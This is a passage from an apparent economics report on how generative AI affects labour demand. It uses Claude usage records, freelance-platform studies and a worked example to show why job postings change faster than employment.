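Whether AI use counts as assistance or delegation depends as much on the product as on the task. When people write a blog post in Claude's chat or office tools, the median conversation takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool mainly for programmers, the median session that produces a post has only one instruction from a person. The same post would count as assisted work in the chat or office tools and probably as delegated work in Claude Code.

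### Why use of AI is not demand for labour

We can't infer from either kind of use how much human work employers want. Suppose one firm uses Claude to replace a clerk who processed 1,000 invoices a month. A second firm, a small builder that had always left its invoices unprocessed, now has Claude process 1,000 a month. The two firms would look identical in Anthropic's records, but only the first needs less human labour than before.

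The records also classify conversations by task, not by the user's job. A shop owner who asks Claude to reconcile a bank statement adds to the count for bookkeeping, even if the shop has never employed a bookkeeper. When Anthropic linked usage to a survey of about 9,700 users in 2026, 23% of respondents were managers, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks. Managers evidently use Claude for many tasks that belong to other occupations. They might once have given some of those tasks to an assistant, but they would have done others themselves or not at all.

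Shares of use are also easy to misread. A rise in office tasks from 10% to 13% of business traffic could mean that firms are automating more clerical work, or that they are using Claude less for something else. Each conversation also counts equally, whether it saves three minutes or a day.

Anthropic's January report also supports the earlier point that exposed tasks are often not the routine ones. Anthropic estimated that tasks in O*NET need 13.2 years of education on average, while the tasks people do with Claude need 14.4. If workers no longer did those tasks, their remaining work would need less education on average. Travel agents, for example, would lose itinerary planning and keep ticket printing and payment collection. For property managers, the remaining work would need more education, because they would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations.

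That calculation assumes that workers stop doing everything Claude can help with. It therefore describes one possible future, and an extreme one.

### Freelance jobs, where one posting is one task

On freelance platforms, clients advertise single pieces of work, such as translating a brochure or building a web page, so a posting is close to what this report calls a task. If a client stops posting translation work, researchers don't have to work out whether a job still exists with different duties.

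Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, divided postings on a large platform into 116 groups by the skills they required. They used GPT-4o to label each group as work that a language model could replace, complement or leave unaffected. After ChatGPT's release, demand for replaceable work such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50% relative to its earlier trend, most steeply for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand rose overall in the complementary and unaffected groups.

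Demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%, and demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled. But demand for beginners fell even among the complementary jobs. This suggests that clients, like the employers in Westby and colleagues' study of postings for permanent staff, wanted more experience.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that postings for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's release, relative to jobs they classed as more dependent on manual skills. Postings for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. The writing and coding jobs that remained were more complex and paid better.

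Their comparison group is a problem for a study of routine work. The jobs they describe as manual-intensive include data and office management, the category closest to data entry. If AI also reduced demand for those jobs, the 21% estimate is too low, and we can't tell from the results how much clerical work was lost. They measured the decline in writing and coding, which are mostly nonroutine.

The rise in complexity also doesn't show that clients rewrote their jobs, since it could come entirely from AI taking over the simple ones. Researchers studying permanent jobs have to remove this composition effect, but in studies of single tasks it is the effect of AI they want to find.

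Freelance data overstate the loss of human work when companies move tasks in-house. A company that used to pay a freelancer to write product descriptions may now ask an employee to write them with ChatGPT. The freelance posting disappears, but a person may still do part of the work.

### Why vacancies change before existing jobs do

The evidence from freelance platforms differs most from the evidence on existing staff. Freelancers have no long-term contract, so clients can stop buying a task within weeks. Employers can also quickly change whom they hire, but most of their staff joined before the change. Job postings can therefore change faster than employment records, which could explain much of the disagreement between them.

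Suppose a firm employs 100 clerks, and 15 leave every year. Routine tasks make up 60% of each clerk's job. The firm then cuts the routine share to 30% for new recruits but leaves the work of existing clerks unchanged. If new and old clerks are equally likely to leave, the two measures change as follows.

| Years after the change | Routine share in new postings | Clerks hired since the change | Average routine share, all clerks |
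|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 55.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 28% | 51.7% |
| 3 | 30% | 39% | 48.4% |

The postings show the whole 30-point fall at once. A survey of all the clerks would show a fall of less than five points after a year, which a small sample could easily miss.

Employment also responds slowly to a fall in hiring. A firm with 100 clerks might normally hire 15 a year to replace those who leave. If AI led it to fill 12% fewer vacancies, it would hire about 13 in the first year and end the year with about 98 clerks. That 1.8% fall would lie within the range that Humlum and Vestergaard could not rule out. Vacancies could therefore fall by as much as Liu and colleagues estimated while employment at adopting firms hardly moved. If the reduction in hiring continued, employment would be about 3% lower after two years.

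Companies' own accounts fit this pattern. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles. Companies that tried AI and gave up are probably missing, because those interviewed were Anthropic's customers. Anthropic itself has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and its hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement, as Wilmers and colleagues found.

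US survey data also suggest that entry into exposed jobs has slowed without a rise in unemployment. Anthropic used a monthly government survey to compare people in the most exposed quarter of jobs with those in jobs that had no observed exposure. The difference in unemployment had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. But among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting a new job in the exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, relative to unexposed ones. The estimate is only just statistically significant, and some of these young people may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to education.

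Existing jobs can also change before postings do. The Danish teachers who began checking homework for signs of AI did so without their schools advertising a vacancy, and a school that recruits a teacher next year may reuse its old advertisement. Such changes make postings understate the effect of AI.

Slower change in existing jobs doesn't explain why junior employment fell at adopting US firms but not at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, since both studies count people in jobs. It also doesn't explain why AI raised the share of routine tasks in Germany while Chinese postings showed a small fall in routine cognitive skills. Those two studies measured different work. The German surveys count machine monitoring as routine and leave out most clerical routines, whereas the Chinese study counts rule-based information processing separately.
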